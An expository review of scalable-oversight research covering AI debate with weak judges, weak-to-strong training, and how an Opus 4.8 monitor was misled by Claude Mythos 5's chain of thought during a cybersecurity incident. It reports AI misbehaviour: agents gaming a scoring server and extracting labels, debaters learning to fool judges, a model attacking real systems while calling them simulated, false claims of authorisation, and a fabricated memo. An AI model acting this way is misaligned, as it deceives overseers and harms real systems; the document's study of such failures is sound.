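The Opus pair shows what a persuasive defence does to a judge. The reported rates imply that 47 of 119 answers from Opus 4.6 were wrong, and that Opus 4.5 judged them as follows:

| What the judge saw | Wrong answers accepted (of 47) | Right answers rejected (of 72) |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 19 | 25 |
| Answer and the proposer's defence | 33 | 3 |
| Full debate | 22 | 1 |

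The proposer's explanations helped the judge recognise right answers that it had failed to understand, but they also persuaded it to accept 14 more wrong ones. Adding the critic reversed most of that increase. With debate, the judge still accepted slightly more wrong answers than when it saw only the answer, so its overall gain came from accepting more right ones. The Qwen3.5-35B and Gemini judges also accepted fewer wrong answers with debate than when they saw only the answer.

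### A critic worth hearing and a judge that checks

According to Elasky and colleagues, the critic has to be better than the unaided judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge has to check the critic's claims. Neither condition held for the gpt-oss pair or the smaller Qwen pair, which is how they explain the two failures.

Claude Opus read transcripts in which the judge had reached the right verdict and noted whether the judge had checked anything itself. The three judges that benefited had checked in 78% to 100% of cases, with or without a critic. gpt-oss-20B checked in 67% of cases when it saw only the answer, but in 16% when it also saw the critic's first statement, because it tended to summarize the critic's claims instead of testing them. No person verified Opus's labels, but labelling errors are unlikely to explain a drop this large. Five pairs are too few to establish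 a rule.

In one programming problem, the judge, Qwen3.5-35B, first accepted a wrong program after tracing the sample inputs. When the critic argued that the program allowed totals too small to be possible, the judge worked through a small case that neither debater had tried and rejected the program. Its checking went wrong on another problem, where it overruled two debaters who correctly agreed that a program worked. It claimed the program had a bug that the code explicitly guarded against.

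Even the successful judges may have contributed little beyond checking, since their scores were within 3 points of the critic's. Replacing Qwen3.5-35B with the 122-billion-parameter model as judge raised macro-F1 from 0.66 to 0.80 for answers alone but left it at about 0.84 for full debates. A weak judge with a good critic can thus do as well as a strong judge, but it will also miss most of the errors the critic misses. The critic in the Opus pair agreed with 24 of the 47 wrong answers, as expected from a copy of the model that wrote them.

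Tests on other material also gave mixed results. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 4.5 debate claims about little-known scientific and technological developments. Human judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% before the debate to 57.6% after it, while consultancy didn't help them. Among the AI judges, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, and the small Gemma-3-4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though that drop could be due to chance.

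Very weak judges may do better if the models cooperate instead of debating. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026), GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 worked through their disagreement step by step. Compared with debate, this raised the weakest judge's accuracy by 6.3% on average but lowered that of two stronger judges by about 3% to 4%. A judge has less to decide when the models have already settled their disagreement, but the models could also agree on a mistake.

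### Better verdicts or better confidence

A judge that reaches more correct verdicts may still be badly calibrated. The judges in the code and puzzle study stated how confident they were in each verdict, but the main results cover only the verdicts. Most of the evidence on calibration comes from human judges.

*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) found that human judges had a lower calibration error in debates than in consultancies. In both, judges were overconfident when they reported confidence of 90% or more. Debates between models had the lowest calibration error, but this was apparently because judges often stayed near 50%, where they were better calibrated.

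*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) reports Brier scores, the average squared difference between a judge's confidence and the outcome (1 if right, 0 if wrong). Lower is better, and always saying 50% scores 0.25. Debate improved human judges' scores from 0.272, slightly worse than always saying 50%, to 0.231, slightly better. Consultancy worsened their scores from 0.266 to 0.335.

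A lower Brier score doesn't prove better calibration, because accuracy also affects it. Suppose a judge always reports 70% confidence, and debate raises its accuracy from 60% to 80%. Its Brier score improves from 0.25 to 0.17, yet its confidence is 10 points off in both cases. The paper's calibration plots are better evidence, and they show that judges are significantly overconfident after consultancy.

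In the study by Carro and colleagues, people who judged a debate were right 61.3% of the time overall and 75.0% of the time when they reported at least 85% confidence. An operator could use their reported confidence to choose which verdicts to review, but the most confident judges were still overconfident by at least 10 percentage points.

The same study has only indirect evidence about model judges, and it is discouraging. The researchers gave copies of Claude Sonnet 4 either a true or a false general belief about the topic, then had them read a debate. In panels of three, judges given the true belief were right 97% of the time after the debate, and those given the false belief were right 4% of the time. Among judges outvoted by their panel, average confidence was 81.5 with the true belief and 78.7 with the false one. Planted beliefs are artificial, but these judges' confidence barely helped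 identify who had been misled.

*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) also reports that human judges differed less from one another in accuracy and calibration after debates than after consultancies, and were slightly more confident.

### Debaters who both expect to win

A judge might also take a debater's confidence as evidence. *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win* (Prasad and Nguyen, 2025) tested whether that confidence is reliable. Ten models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3-mini, debated six policy motions over three rounds. After each speech, every model privately estimated its probability of winning. Only one side can win, so these estimates should average 50%.

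| Set-up (60 debates each) | After the opening speech | After the closing speech | Debates in which both sides ended above 75% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two different models | 72.9% | 83.3% | 61.7% |
| A model against its own copy | 64.1% | 75.2% | 35.0% |
| Own copy, told that its chance is exactly 50% | 50.0% | 57.1% | 0% |

Hearing the other side's arguments made the models more confident, when on average it should have made no difference. Even models told they had a 50% chance of winning became more confident. Prasad and Nguyen found no sign that larger models or reasoning models were less prone to this, though all ten models they tested are now old.

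A judge that treats "I am 83% sure" as an 83% chance would make the same error. The risk is greatest in consultancy, where the judge hears only one such number. In a debate, two claims of 83% add up to 166%, so even a weak judge can see that at least one is too high. Scaling both down equally to total 100% leaves each at 50%, so the judge has to decide on the arguments. The models were also estimating their chance of winning rather than of being correct, so a debater with a false but persuasive case could be right to expect a win.

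### How far apart the judge and the debaters can be

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight*, studied how oversight depends on the difference in skill between overseer and overseen. They used Elo ratings, which come from chess. Each player has a number, and the difference between two players' numbers predicts how often each will win:

chance that A beats B = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

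R_A and R_B are the two players' ratings. Players with equal ratings each win half the time. A player rated 200 points below their opponent wins 24% of games, and one rated 400 points below wins 9%. Researchers estimate the ratings by finding the numbers that best fit the results of many games.

The study treated oversight as a contest of this kind in four games: debate, the party game Mafia, finding backdoors in code, and a war game. It also considered nested oversight, in which a trusted model checks a somewhat stronger one, which then checks the next. Elasky and colleagues note that debate had the highest success rate of the four at a given Elo gap, but success fell in every game as the overseen system became stronger.

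Splitting the gap between an overseer and its target into steps helps only up to a point, because every step must work. Suppose, as an invented example, that overseeing is easier than deceiving by 300 rating points. An overseer 400 points weaker than its target is then effectively 100 points behind and succeeds 36% of the time. With two steps of 200 points, each step succeeds 64% of the time, and both succeed 41% of the time. With four steps of 100 points, each step succeeds 76% of the time, but all four succeed only 33% of the time.

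In debate, that bonus would have to come from an advantage in arguing for the truth. In 2024, Kenton and colleagues tested for this advantage by rating each of five debaters separately on defending correct and incorrect answers. All five rated higher when they defended the correct answer. But the advantage didn't clearly grow as the debaters became stronger, so it may not keep pace with a widening gap between debaters and judge.

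### When debaters learn what the judge likes

All of these debaters were following prompts. Debaters trained to win are a harder test, because they can learn the judge's weaknesses. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), Kenton, Janzer and colleagues trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on mathematics problems, with the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as a fixed judge. Without a critic, the model learned to write wrong solutions that the judge accepted, so its reward rose while its accuracy fell. The judge's verdicts stayed reliable for much longer when the researchers trained a critic alongside the model.

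This worked only because the researchers limited the critic to 150 words. In early runs without a limit, the critiques kept getting longer and won almost every time, whether or not the solution was right, because the judge favored length. But the limit also keeps a critic from fully explaining a subtle mistake.

### Flaws that neither side can find

The main theoretical objection to debate is obfuscated arguments. A dishonest debater presents an argument with a thousand steps, one of which is wrong, and may not know which one. The honest debater can tell that the conclusion is false but can't find the bad step either. When the judge asks where the mistake is, the honest debater has no answer and looks like the one bluffing.

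A judge that checks 50 of the thousand steps at random has only a 5% chance of reaching the bad one. Checking can also lead it to reject sound arguments. If it wrongly faults 2% of good steps and rejects an argument at the first fault, it will accept only 36% of sound arguments after 50 checks. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) analyses this trade-off between accepting false claims and rejecting true ones. Small checks can give a guarantee when each has a known chance of exposing a false claim. Some tasks provide such checks, for example a randomized test for whether someone has multiplied two large matrices correctly, but ordinary arguments usually don't.

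*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2025) offers a reply in which one model, the prover, breaks its claim into smaller claims. The other, the estimator, says how probable each smaller claim is and doesn't have to find the flaw. The prover then picks an estimate it considers wrong and says whether it is too high or too low. The two models repeat the process on that smaller claim until they reach one the judge can decide.

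Suppose an argument has 100 steps, exactly one of which is wrong, and the estimator gives each step a 99% chance of being right. If the steps are independent, the whole argument has only a 37% chance of being sound, so it fails to convince. A prover that doesn't know where the flaw is can't show that any particular estimate is mistaken, so it no longer gains an advantage by making an argument whose flaw nobody can find.

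The same arithmetic can make a sound argument look unlikely. If all 100 steps are right but the estimator gives each one 99%, their combined probability is again 37%, and the honest prover has to win a dispute over a single percentage point. The protocol's guarantee therefore applies only to stable arguments, whose conclusions don't depend on such small differences. Many long proofs are not stable, since one wrong step can invalidate them.

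The judge must also decide the smallest claims correctly, which may be hard. Zhang and colleagues cite experiments in which each person judged a single step of an argument without seeing the rest. The participants caught some invalid arguments, but their judgments of individual steps varied widely, and the combined verdict was unreliable.

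## Training a strong model on a weaker model's labels

Debate is meant to improve a weak judge's verdicts. Another approach is to train the strong model on the weak model's verdicts, even though many will be wrong, in the hope that it won't learn the mistakes. Researchers call it weak-to-strong generalization when the strong model ends up more accurate than the weak model that labelled its training data. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI studied this in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023) as a stand-in for people supervising models more capable than themselves.

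### The 2023 experiment

Burns and colleagues fine-tuned a small model, the supervisor, on correct answers and had it label new examples. They then trained a much larger model, the student, on those labels. To find out how well the student could have done, they trained another copy of it on correct answers, and they called that copy's accuracy the ceiling. At the widest gap, a model at about the level of GPT-2 supervised GPT-4. They measured success as

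performance gap recovered = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor)

In one test, AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, labelled the pictures used to train a newer vision model. AlexNet got 56.6% right and the newer model got 64.2%, compared with 74.9% when the newer model was trained on correct labels. Training on AlexNet's labels therefore closed 7.6 points of the 18.3-point gap, or 42%. The research group EleutherAI points out that a student that copied its supervisor perfectly, including its errors, would close none of the gap.

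The main experiments used three kinds of task:

| Task | Gap recovered by plain training on weak labels | What improved it |
|---|---|---|
| 22 sets of yes-or-no language questions | About 25% (median) with the weakest supervisor and GPT-4, often above 50% with better supervisors | A confidence loss, to nearly 80% with the weakest supervisor |
| Chess puzzles | Near zero with the weakest supervisors, above 40% for small capability gaps | Training models of intermediate size in between |
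| Predicting which of two ChatGPT responses people prefer | About 10%, almost never above 20% | First training the student on the text of the conversations, by 10 to 20 points |

Reward modelling, the last of the three tasks, is the closest to a judge's ordinary work and had the worst results. On chess puzzles, larger students recovered less of the gap, and some students with very weak supervisors did worse than the same model with no puzzle training.

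### Letting the student overrule its supervisor

Under plain training, students agreed with their supervisors more often than the supervisors were right, so they must have copied some errors. The confidence loss reduces this copying by mixing the student's own answer into the training target. For a yes-or-no question, the target is

target = (1 − α) × w + α × s

Here w is the supervisor's probability of "yes", and s is the student's current answer, rounded to 1 for "yes" or 0 for "no". The weight α rises from 0 over the first fifth of training, reaching 0.75 for the largest students.

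Suppose the supervisor gives "yes" a probability of 0.9 and the student gives it 0.2. Plain training would pull the student towards 0.9. With α at 0.75, the student's answer rounds to 0 and the target is 0.25 × 0.9 = 0.225, which is still a "no". Even a supervisor probability of 1 would raise the target only to 0.25. Once α has reached its full value, a label can make the student more or less confident in its answer, but the target always favours the same answer as the student.

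The rounding also discards the student's confidence. The cutoff is set so that half the answers in each batch round to "yes", and this example assumes it is 0.5. A student that gives "yes" a probability of 0.45 is nearly evenly split, but its target is the same 0.225, so training makes it more confident without any new evidence. *Bayesian WeakS-to-Strong from Text Classification to Generation* (2024) describes the added term as self-training meant to increase the strong model's confidence in itself.

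So the method works partly by trusting the strong student's confidence over the weak supervisor's. In a hypothetical example, the supervisor gets 70 of 100 questions right and the student's own answers are right on 85. They disagree on 35 questions, of which the student gets 25 right and the supervisor 10. If the student keeps all of its own answers and the ceiling is 90, it recovers 75% of the gap between 70 and 90. But the supervisor was right on 10 of the student's 15 errors, and the loss favored the student's wrong answer each time. A high recovery therefore doesn't show that the weak model can tell when the strong model's confidence is unearned, because the method doesn't require it to.

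The measurements fit this account. The confidence loss made students agree less with their supervisors, mainly on questions the supervisors got wrong. In a few settings, students matched the correct answers more often than they matched the labels they were trained on.

Trusting GPT-4 over a GPT-2-level model carried little risk on these tasks. Burns and colleagues note that the strong model had probably seen many of them, at least indirectly, in pretraining, and that knowledge beyond human level may be harder to draw out. When the supervisor was nearly as capable as the student, the confidence loss did slightly worse than plain training, probably because the labels deserved more weight. *Revisiting Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Theory and Practice* (2025) found that the loss helped only slightly, though with α set to 0.2.

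### Telling whether the student was right to disagree

Burns and colleagues left open whether anyone could estimate the student's errors without correct labels. Li and Cai (2026) proved in *Accuracy Is Not Value* that this is impossible in general, at least for a simplified student whose predictions depend linearly on its training labels. They constructed two cases that have the same inputs, supervisors and trained students, and differ only in the correct answers. Training on the same supervisor's labels reduces the squared error by 3 in one case and increases it by 1 in the other. Someone who sees no correct answers can't tell the two cases apart, so any rule they use to decide whether the training helped must be wrong at least half the time in one of them.

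A supervisor's accuracy isn't enough to predict the student's accuracy either, since the student may filter out some errors and inherit others. In another of Li and Cai's examples, the supervisors have an average squared error of 5 in both cases, but the student's error is 3 in one and 6 in the other. A limited number of correct labels solves this problem. The number needed to choose among supervisors depends on how many supervisors there are and how their students differ, not on the size of the student. The proofs don't apply directly to fine-tuning a language model, which is not linear, but the obstacle they describe doesn't depend on the student being simple.

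The measure can also give a supervisor credit for what the student could already do. In *Trust Functions*, Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi (2026) used OLMo2-1B, which was right 43.1% of the time, to label multiple-choice questions for training OLMo2-13B. The student scored 73.8% before any training, 74.7% after training on randomly chosen weak labels, and 81.2% after training on correct ones. The student trained on weak labels recovered 83% of the gap between the supervisor's accuracy and that of the student trained on correct labels, but the untrained student would already have recovered 81%. Uzunoğlu and colleagues instead measure the gap from the untrained student's accuracy, and by that measure the weak labels recovered 12%.

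### Using the weak model's own confidence

A weak model that can't detect a strong model's errors may still be able to identify which of its own labels are reliable. Burns and colleagues tried keeping only the 5% to 20% of labels to which the weak model assigned the highest confidence. This helped when about 60% of the weak model's labels were correct, but not when 70% to 80% were.

Afzali, Jeon and Brbić (2026), in *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger*, keep every label but give the confident ones more influence. They fine-tuned small models with 125 million or 0.5 billion parameters on 30% of a set of human preferences between pairs of responses. Each small model then scored the remaining pairs, and a larger model, with up to 14 billion parameters, learned from its choices. Each pair's weight in training was

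weight = 2 × (1 / (1 + e^(−d)) − 0.5)

where d is the difference between the two responses' scores. A difference of 0.2 gives a weight of 0.10, and a difference of 2 gives 0.76, so near-ties hardly affect the larger model.

A separate reward model judged whether the larger model's responses improved after preference training. In the main comparison, the share that improved was a little over 3 percentage points higher with weighted weak labels than with human labels on the same pairs. Weighted weak labels also beat an earlier method that used weak labels without weights, by about the same margin. With 30% of the human labels, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model averaged 70.6%, compared with 65.1% for one trained on all of them.

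Some of the gain over the earlier method may come from better labels, since its small models agreed with human preferences only about 55% of the time, compared with 65% for the new ones. In a more convincing comparison, which kept the small model fixed, letting the weights range from 0 to 1 instead of 0.5 to 1 raised the average from 69.4% to 72.7%. The new small models agreed with people between 63% and 69% of the time, which is in or near the range where Burns and colleagues found that filtering by confidence helped.

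The benefit was smaller for the larger student model. On one dataset of helpful and harmless responses, weighted labels beat human labels by 10 points for a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model and by 2 points for the 14-billion-parameter one. On the larger model, the earlier method did slightly better than weighted labels. All of these figures come from single training runs. Human labels are also a weaker baseline than they seem, because people often disagree about which response is better.

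Uzunoğlu and colleagues instead rated each label with a probe on the weak model's activations at the end of its answer. On the multiple-choice questions, the probe separated right labels from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.92. Training OLMo2-13B only on the labels the probe rated highest gave 80.9%, almost as good as training on correct labels, while selecting labels by the weak model's token probabilities gave 75.1%. Training the probe required correct answers, although they could come from a different benchmark. The probe also did worse when the format changed, for example from multiple-choice questions to chess.

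Both methods estimate when the *weak* model is right. Neither looks at how sure the strong model is, so neither can detect its overconfidence.

### Critiques instead of verdicts

A weak model can give a useful critique of an answer without knowing whether the answer is right, whereas a grade is useful only if the model judges the whole answer correctly. For example, a model that can't follow a proof may still flag n = 0 as a case to check. The strong model can then check whether the proof covers that case and repair the gap if it doesn't. Jin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners*, argue that such a critic only has to suggest a useful direction without misleading the stronger model.

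In their first test, a strong model answered a question, a weak model criticized the answer, and the strong model revised it. They repeated this up to 16 times per question. On 60 competition mathematics problems, Qwen3-8B's accuracy on the first attempt rose from 71.7% to 75.0%, which is two more problems, with help from Qwen3-1.7B, which solved 40.0% alone. The other tests used Phi-4, with 14 billion parameters, and a critic with 3.8 billion:

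| Share of questions with at least one right answer in 16 attempts | Graduate-level science | Following instructions |
|---|---|---|
| No critique or revision | 83.8% | 77.8% |
| Critique of each answer | 90.4% | 90.8% |
| One critique chosen at random and reused | 87.4% | 88.5% |
| One critique that had spoiled a right answer, reused | 83.3% | 88.0% |

The quality of the critique mattered a great deal in science. In instruction following, though, even critiques chosen because they had done harm preserved about 10 of the 13 points gained, so much of the benefit may come from giving the strong model a second try. Testing revision without a critique would have settled this, but Jin and colleagues didn't do so. The table also counts a question as solved if any of 16 attempts is right, and a user would still have to work out which attempt that was.

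The strong model was then trained to give, without a critique, the answer it would have given with one. Average accuracy rose from 61.6% to 68.7% on instructions. On 121 science questions, it rose from 38.2% to a peak of 42.7%, then fell to 39.3% by the end of training. The training used only critiques that led to a correct revised answer, so it needed an answer key.

Critiques ask less of the weak model than debate does, because the strong model makes the final decision instead of the weak one. But the strong model can reject a good critique when it is confidently wrong, or abandon a correct answer because of a bad critique. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did the latter when an auditor's polite remark led it to invent a setup fee.

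### Automated researchers

By 2026, AI agents were also working on the problem. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 a shared forum, tools for training models, and a server that scored their methods by the share of the performance gap recovered. A Qwen model with 0.5 billion parameters supervised one with 4 billion in predicting which of two chat responses people prefer. Two human researchers had recovered 23% of the gap after seven days of tuning four existing methods. The agents recovered 97% within five days, using 800 hours of combined work and about $18,000. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) gives the same figures.

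The agents also tried to game the scoring. On mathematics, one ignored the supervisor and had the student choose the most common answer to each problem, which was usually right. On coding, agents ran the programs to see whether they worked. Some tried many random seeds and kept the one that scored highest, and some extracted correct labels from the server by changing one prediction at a time and watching the score. Anthropic detected and disqualified the gamed entries. But the agents could submit as often as they liked, and Wen and colleagues acknowledge that this in effect turned the test set into a tuning set, so the 97% may be somewhat inflated.

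Tests on other tasks are more informative. The best method recovered 94% of the gap on mathematics and 47% on coding, where the human baseline was about half as high. Another method recovered 75% on mathematics but lowered coding performance, because it relied heavily on the student's untrained predictions, which were much worse on code.

Several of the agents' methods rely on the student's confidence, as the 2023 loss did. One, which recovered 93% on the chat task, searches the student's activations for a direction that seems to separate true from false, then gives little weight to any label that disagrees with it. Another, which recovered 78%, estimates how reliable each weak label is and uses the student's own preference when the label looks unreliable. Anthropic tried this second method on Claude Sonnet 4 with its production training system, and the gain was half a point, which was within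 the noise. According to Wen and colleagues, the untrained model's preferences between responses were too weak to correct the labels, though they suspect that letting it reason before choosing might have strengthened them.

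## A monitor misled by a model's stated beliefs

Methods that train a strong model on weak labels deliberately let the strong model's confidence outweigh its supervisor's. A monitor that reads a strong model's reasoning can also defer to the model's confidence, though nobody intends it to. Anthropic found an example when it tested one of its monitors on the record of a cybersecurity exercise that had gone wrong.

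Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four incidents, including one from an exercise in which Claude Mythos 5 had to find a piece of data hidden in a fictional company's network. The prompt stated that the model had no internet access, but a configuration mistake gave it access, and it took harmful actions against real systems. Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote in its chain of thought that it was in a simulation, despite strong evidence that it wasn't.

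The model confidently and wrongly claimed "This is a simulation", much as it might state a wrong date. It treated its actions as harmless because of this claim, so a judge that accepted the claim would probably accept the actions too.

### The same actions with and without the reasoning

The monitor, which reviews records after the fact, was Claude Opus 4.8 with a prompt describing what to look for, followed by a second filter. When it could read Mythos 5's reasoning, it flagged about 1% of the model's actions, and Anthropic concludes that the monitor would probably have missed the incident. When Anthropic removed the reasoning and left the user's messages, the tool calls and their results, the monitor flagged about 50%. The reasoning had led the monitor to treat the activity as permitted.

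One-sided arguments had a similar effect in the debate experiments, where a proposer's defence led Opus 4.5 to accept more wrong answers to puzzles. Here the monitor read only arguments that the situation was simulated. Checking for a mismatch between reasoning and behaviour wouldn't have helped, because the model's actions were consistent with its stated belief.

Anthropic ran the same monitor on two of the other incidents, along with safeguards that it had built for other purposes:

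| Monitor | Mythos 5 | Opus 4.7 | Internal research model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 monitor, reasoning shown | About 1% of actions flagged | About 50% of actions flagged during the attack | Incident caught |
| Opus 4.8 monitor, reasoning removed | About 50% flagged | Not reported | Incident probably missed |
| Auto mode, which blocks dangerous actions in Anthropic's coding tool | 66% blocked | 55% blocked | 7% blocked |
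| Classifiers that block hacking | Over 40% of turns flagged | Over 40% of turns flagged | Over 40% of turns flagged |

The last column shows why hiding the reasoning isn't a general solution. The monitor caught the internal research model only because that model's reasoning identified the harm it was doing, which wasn't obvious from its actions alone. UK AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, a summary of a report based on 25 expert interviews, lists reasoning, actions and internal activations as separate things an overseer can examine. The experts disagreed about whether monitoring actions, with safeguards such as blocking, will be enough to prevent harm.

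An operator could run the monitor twice, once with the reasoning and once without, and review any record that either run flags. That would have caught all three incidents. It would also produce more false flags, and Anthropic doesn't report how many harmless actions the monitor flags without the reasoning. That number matters a lot because severe incidents are so rare. A search of roughly 481 million transcripts found none as severe beyond the four already known.

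The hacking classifiers caught the Mythos 5 incident without judging the model's certainty. They detect hacking whether or not the target is real, and they responded to the exercise's instructions before the model acted. Anthropic doesn't use them in cybersecurity tests because they would flag too much legitimate work. Anthropic says a newer monitor, built to stop models from leaving their test environments, also catches these behaviours reliably.

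### Whether the monitor was the weaker model

In trusted monitoring, a trusted weaker model reviews the actions of an untrusted stronger one. This depends on the weaker model being able to judge whether the stronger one's stated reasons justify its actions. The Mythos 5 incident shows how this judgment can fail, but Anthropic doesn't say how Opus 4.8 and Mythos 5 compare in ability. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, found that Mythos 5 solved some hard software tasks that no public model METR had previously tested could solve. This suggests that Mythos 5 was the more capable of the two, but it isn't a direct comparison, and skill at software tasks may be a poor guide to how easily a model is persuaded.

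Opus 4.8 may also have been a poor choice of monitor for reasons unrelated to its general ability. In another test, Anthropic placed nine models in the middle of the incident records, as if they had taken the earlier actions themselves, and asked whether the systems were real. On the records of Mythos 5 and the internal research model, Opus 4.8 and Mythos 5 acknowledged that the systems were real least often, in at most about 22% of answers. Claude Mythos 5.1, a newer model, did so in about 65% and 79%, respectively. Continuing a record is different from reviewing it, but the result suggests that Opus 4.8 tended to make the same mistake as the model it was monitoring. A monitor less prone to that mistake might have been less persuaded by the model's reasoning, even if it was no more capable than Opus 4.8.

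### From what the model said to what it believed

Anthropic had at first accepted the model's account too. In July, its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) stated that Claude believed the systems were part of the exercise, and judged the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". It did note that some of Mythos 5's reasons were poor. The model had taken the systems' 2026 date as proof that someone had staged them, though the date was correct.

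By September, Anthropic had concluded that the reasoning was biased towards continuing the task. It wrote that "we should have avoided making such strong claims about what Claude believed" based only on the model's statements, and attributed the mistake partly to wanting to disclose the incidents quickly. By then, the researchers had tested the stated belief in several ways, some of which a weaker judge could also use.

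In the simplest test, fresh copies of Mythos 5 each saw the result of a single tool call, without the rest of the record, and said whether it came from a real or a simulated system. The copies labelled 79% of the results as real. In the original run, the model had clearly treated only three results, or about 1%, as real. It had treated 72% as part of the simulation and hadn't addressed the question for the rest. Mythos 5 could therefore recognise the evidence on its own, but not in the context of its earlier decisions.

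A weaker judge that could query the answering model could run this test without understanding networks. It would only have to collect that model's labels and compare them with the original reasoning. Labelling the evidence without the model's help would be harder, since the judge would have to know, for instance, what a genuine security certificate looks like.

The gap between 79% and 1% is too large to ignore, but it doesn't measure the bias exactly. A good simulation also produces realistic results, and a fresh copy might label many of those as real. Anthropic doesn't report how the copies labelled results from a genuine simulation. The original model also had some reason to doubt what it saw, because its prompt falsely said there was no internet access. The fresh copies weren't given that statement.

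### Asking the model again

In the second test, the researchers stopped the record at many points, inserted a question, and sampled the model's answers. Soon after Mythos 5 committed to its harmful plan, about 88% of its answers acknowledged that its actions might affect real systems. The share fell to about 15% within 200 actions and later to almost zero, although the evidence that the systems were real kept growing. It then rose to about 40% after the software condensed the earlier part of the record to save space.

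The answers also depended on who would supposedly read them. The share of answers acknowledging possible harm rose from 13% to 27% when the model was asked for a private note that the operators wouldn't see. A judge that took either percentage as a measure of the model's certainty would partly be measuring the wording of the question.

When the model did admit some chance of harm, the researchers asked why it was continuing. In 56% of these cases it withdrew the admission and insisted that the environment was simulated. It stopped or limited what it was doing in only 7%. In one exchange, it first gave a 5% probability that its target was real. When asked why it was proceeding, it called the figure a lazy hedge and lowered it to 1% or 2%. The revision was unwarranted because the model had received no new evidence.

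A weaker judge could ask such questions and notice when two answers conflict. It wouldn't need to know whether the target was real, because two incompatible answers can't both be honest reports of the same belief. But the conflict wouldn't show which answer to trust, or whether the model had a settled belief.

Asking about the basis for a claim can sometimes show that it has none. Opus 4.7 had recognised that its target was a real company, but in 75% of its answers it said it was authorised to access the system, and in one it put the probability at 95%. When the researchers asked who had granted the authorisation and whether it covered a real company's live system, the model conceded every time that it didn't. Any judge can ask who gave permission. The concession alone proves little, since models also abandon correct claims when a user challenges them, but here the judge could check the prompt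 and find no such permission.

### Changing the evidence

The third test measured whether the stated belief affected what the model did. The researchers edited the record so that the systems looked either more real or more obviously simulated, then let Mythos 5 continue. When it was about to commit to its plan, signs of a real system raised the share of runs in which it said the target might be real from about 11% to 88%. But it went ahead with the plan about 45% of the time either way.

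So what the model said changed with the evidence, but its behaviour didn't. This makes it hard for a judge to infer certainty from behaviour, because a model that goes ahead may be sure that the target is simulated, or it may be unsure and go ahead regardless. Mythos 5 abandoned that route in every run only when the edited record stated outright that the target was on the public internet, and even then it looked for a simulated alternative in 22% of runs.

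Opus 4.7 gave a different result. Further evidence that the company was real had almost no effect, which is expected because the model already believed this. A notice that access was not permitted reduced the share of runs in which it engaged with the system from about 69% to 23%, and most of the remaining activity was reading. So its claim to be authorised, though false, seems to have influenced its behaviour.

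A weaker judge could carry out part of this test, since deciding whether a model took a particular action is fairly easy, and Anthropic used language models for the grading. Writing convincing edits takes more knowledge, and someone must be able to restart the answering model from the middle of a record, as in the replays that measure the effect of pushback. The test is therefore more useful for investigating an incident than for stopping one. Anthropic's researchers couldn't check all of the grading by hand, and they trusted differences between conditions more than any single rate.

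The researchers also examined the model's activations, with weaker results. One tool translates activations into a written description. For 44 (19%) of the 234 actions where Mythos 5 explicitly called the environment simulated, the description indicated that it was real, although the nearby text expressed no such doubt. A second tool found traces of words like "probably" and "perhaps" slightly more often where the model called the environment simulated (11.6% of positions) than in comparable text (8.2%). Anthropic regards this as weak evidence that some statements were more confident than the model's internal state. The first tool can produce false descriptions. The researchers also found no sign that the model knew it was being misleading. A judge without access to the activations couldn't run these tests.

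A record of the model's past accuracy might have misled the monitor further. Many of Anthropic's training environments are simulations, so a model is right when it calls one of them simulated. Anthropic suspects that this has biased its models towards assuming a simulation whenever they are unsure. A judge calibrated on the same environments would learn to trust the claim. It would then be overconfident in the rare case where the internet was real, unless something like a log of network connections showed that it was.

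### Checking facts instead of accepting an explanation

A judge that never has to assess the explanation should be harder to persuade. Zhou, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *FORMALJUDGE*, have a language model answer simple yes-or-no questions about what an agent did, and a logic solver combines the answers into a verdict. For deception, there are 15 questions, each shown with only the part of the record it requires. One of the rules is

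deceptive = a tool failed AND the agent gave a substantive answer AND the agent did not disclose the problem

In one case, an agent had to summarize three ethical dilemmas from a document. The tool for reading the document failed, but the agent wrote a detailed memo as if it had read the document. An ordinary judge model, even when reasoning step by step, called the agent honest because the memo was coherent. The rule detected the deception from three facts that did not depend on how well the memo read.

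The researchers tested judges and agents from the Qwen2.5 family, with 7 to 72 billion parameters, on 200 deceptive and 200 honest records for each size of agent. Ordinary judges' accuracy fell from 78–85% on the smallest agents to 62–71% on the largest. With the rules, accuracy stayed between 91% and 96%, and the 7-billion-parameter judge assessed the 72-billion-parameter agent correctly more than 90% of the time. These models are old, but the size gap between judge and agent is far wider than in most tests of weak judges.

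The test favoured the method, though. To create deceptive records, Zhou and colleagues broke the agent's tools and expected deception if it then gave a substantive answer without disclosing the problem. This nearly repeats the rule above, so a judge that got the three facts right would almost always match the label. (Elsewhere, the paper says the labels came from a majority vote of three frontier models.) Most of the ordinary judges had to decide for themselves what counted as deceptive. That advantage can't explain the whole gain, because a judge told to write a program checking much the same points did worse. With Claude Opus 4.5 judging the largest agent, the program approach scored 73% and the rules 94%.

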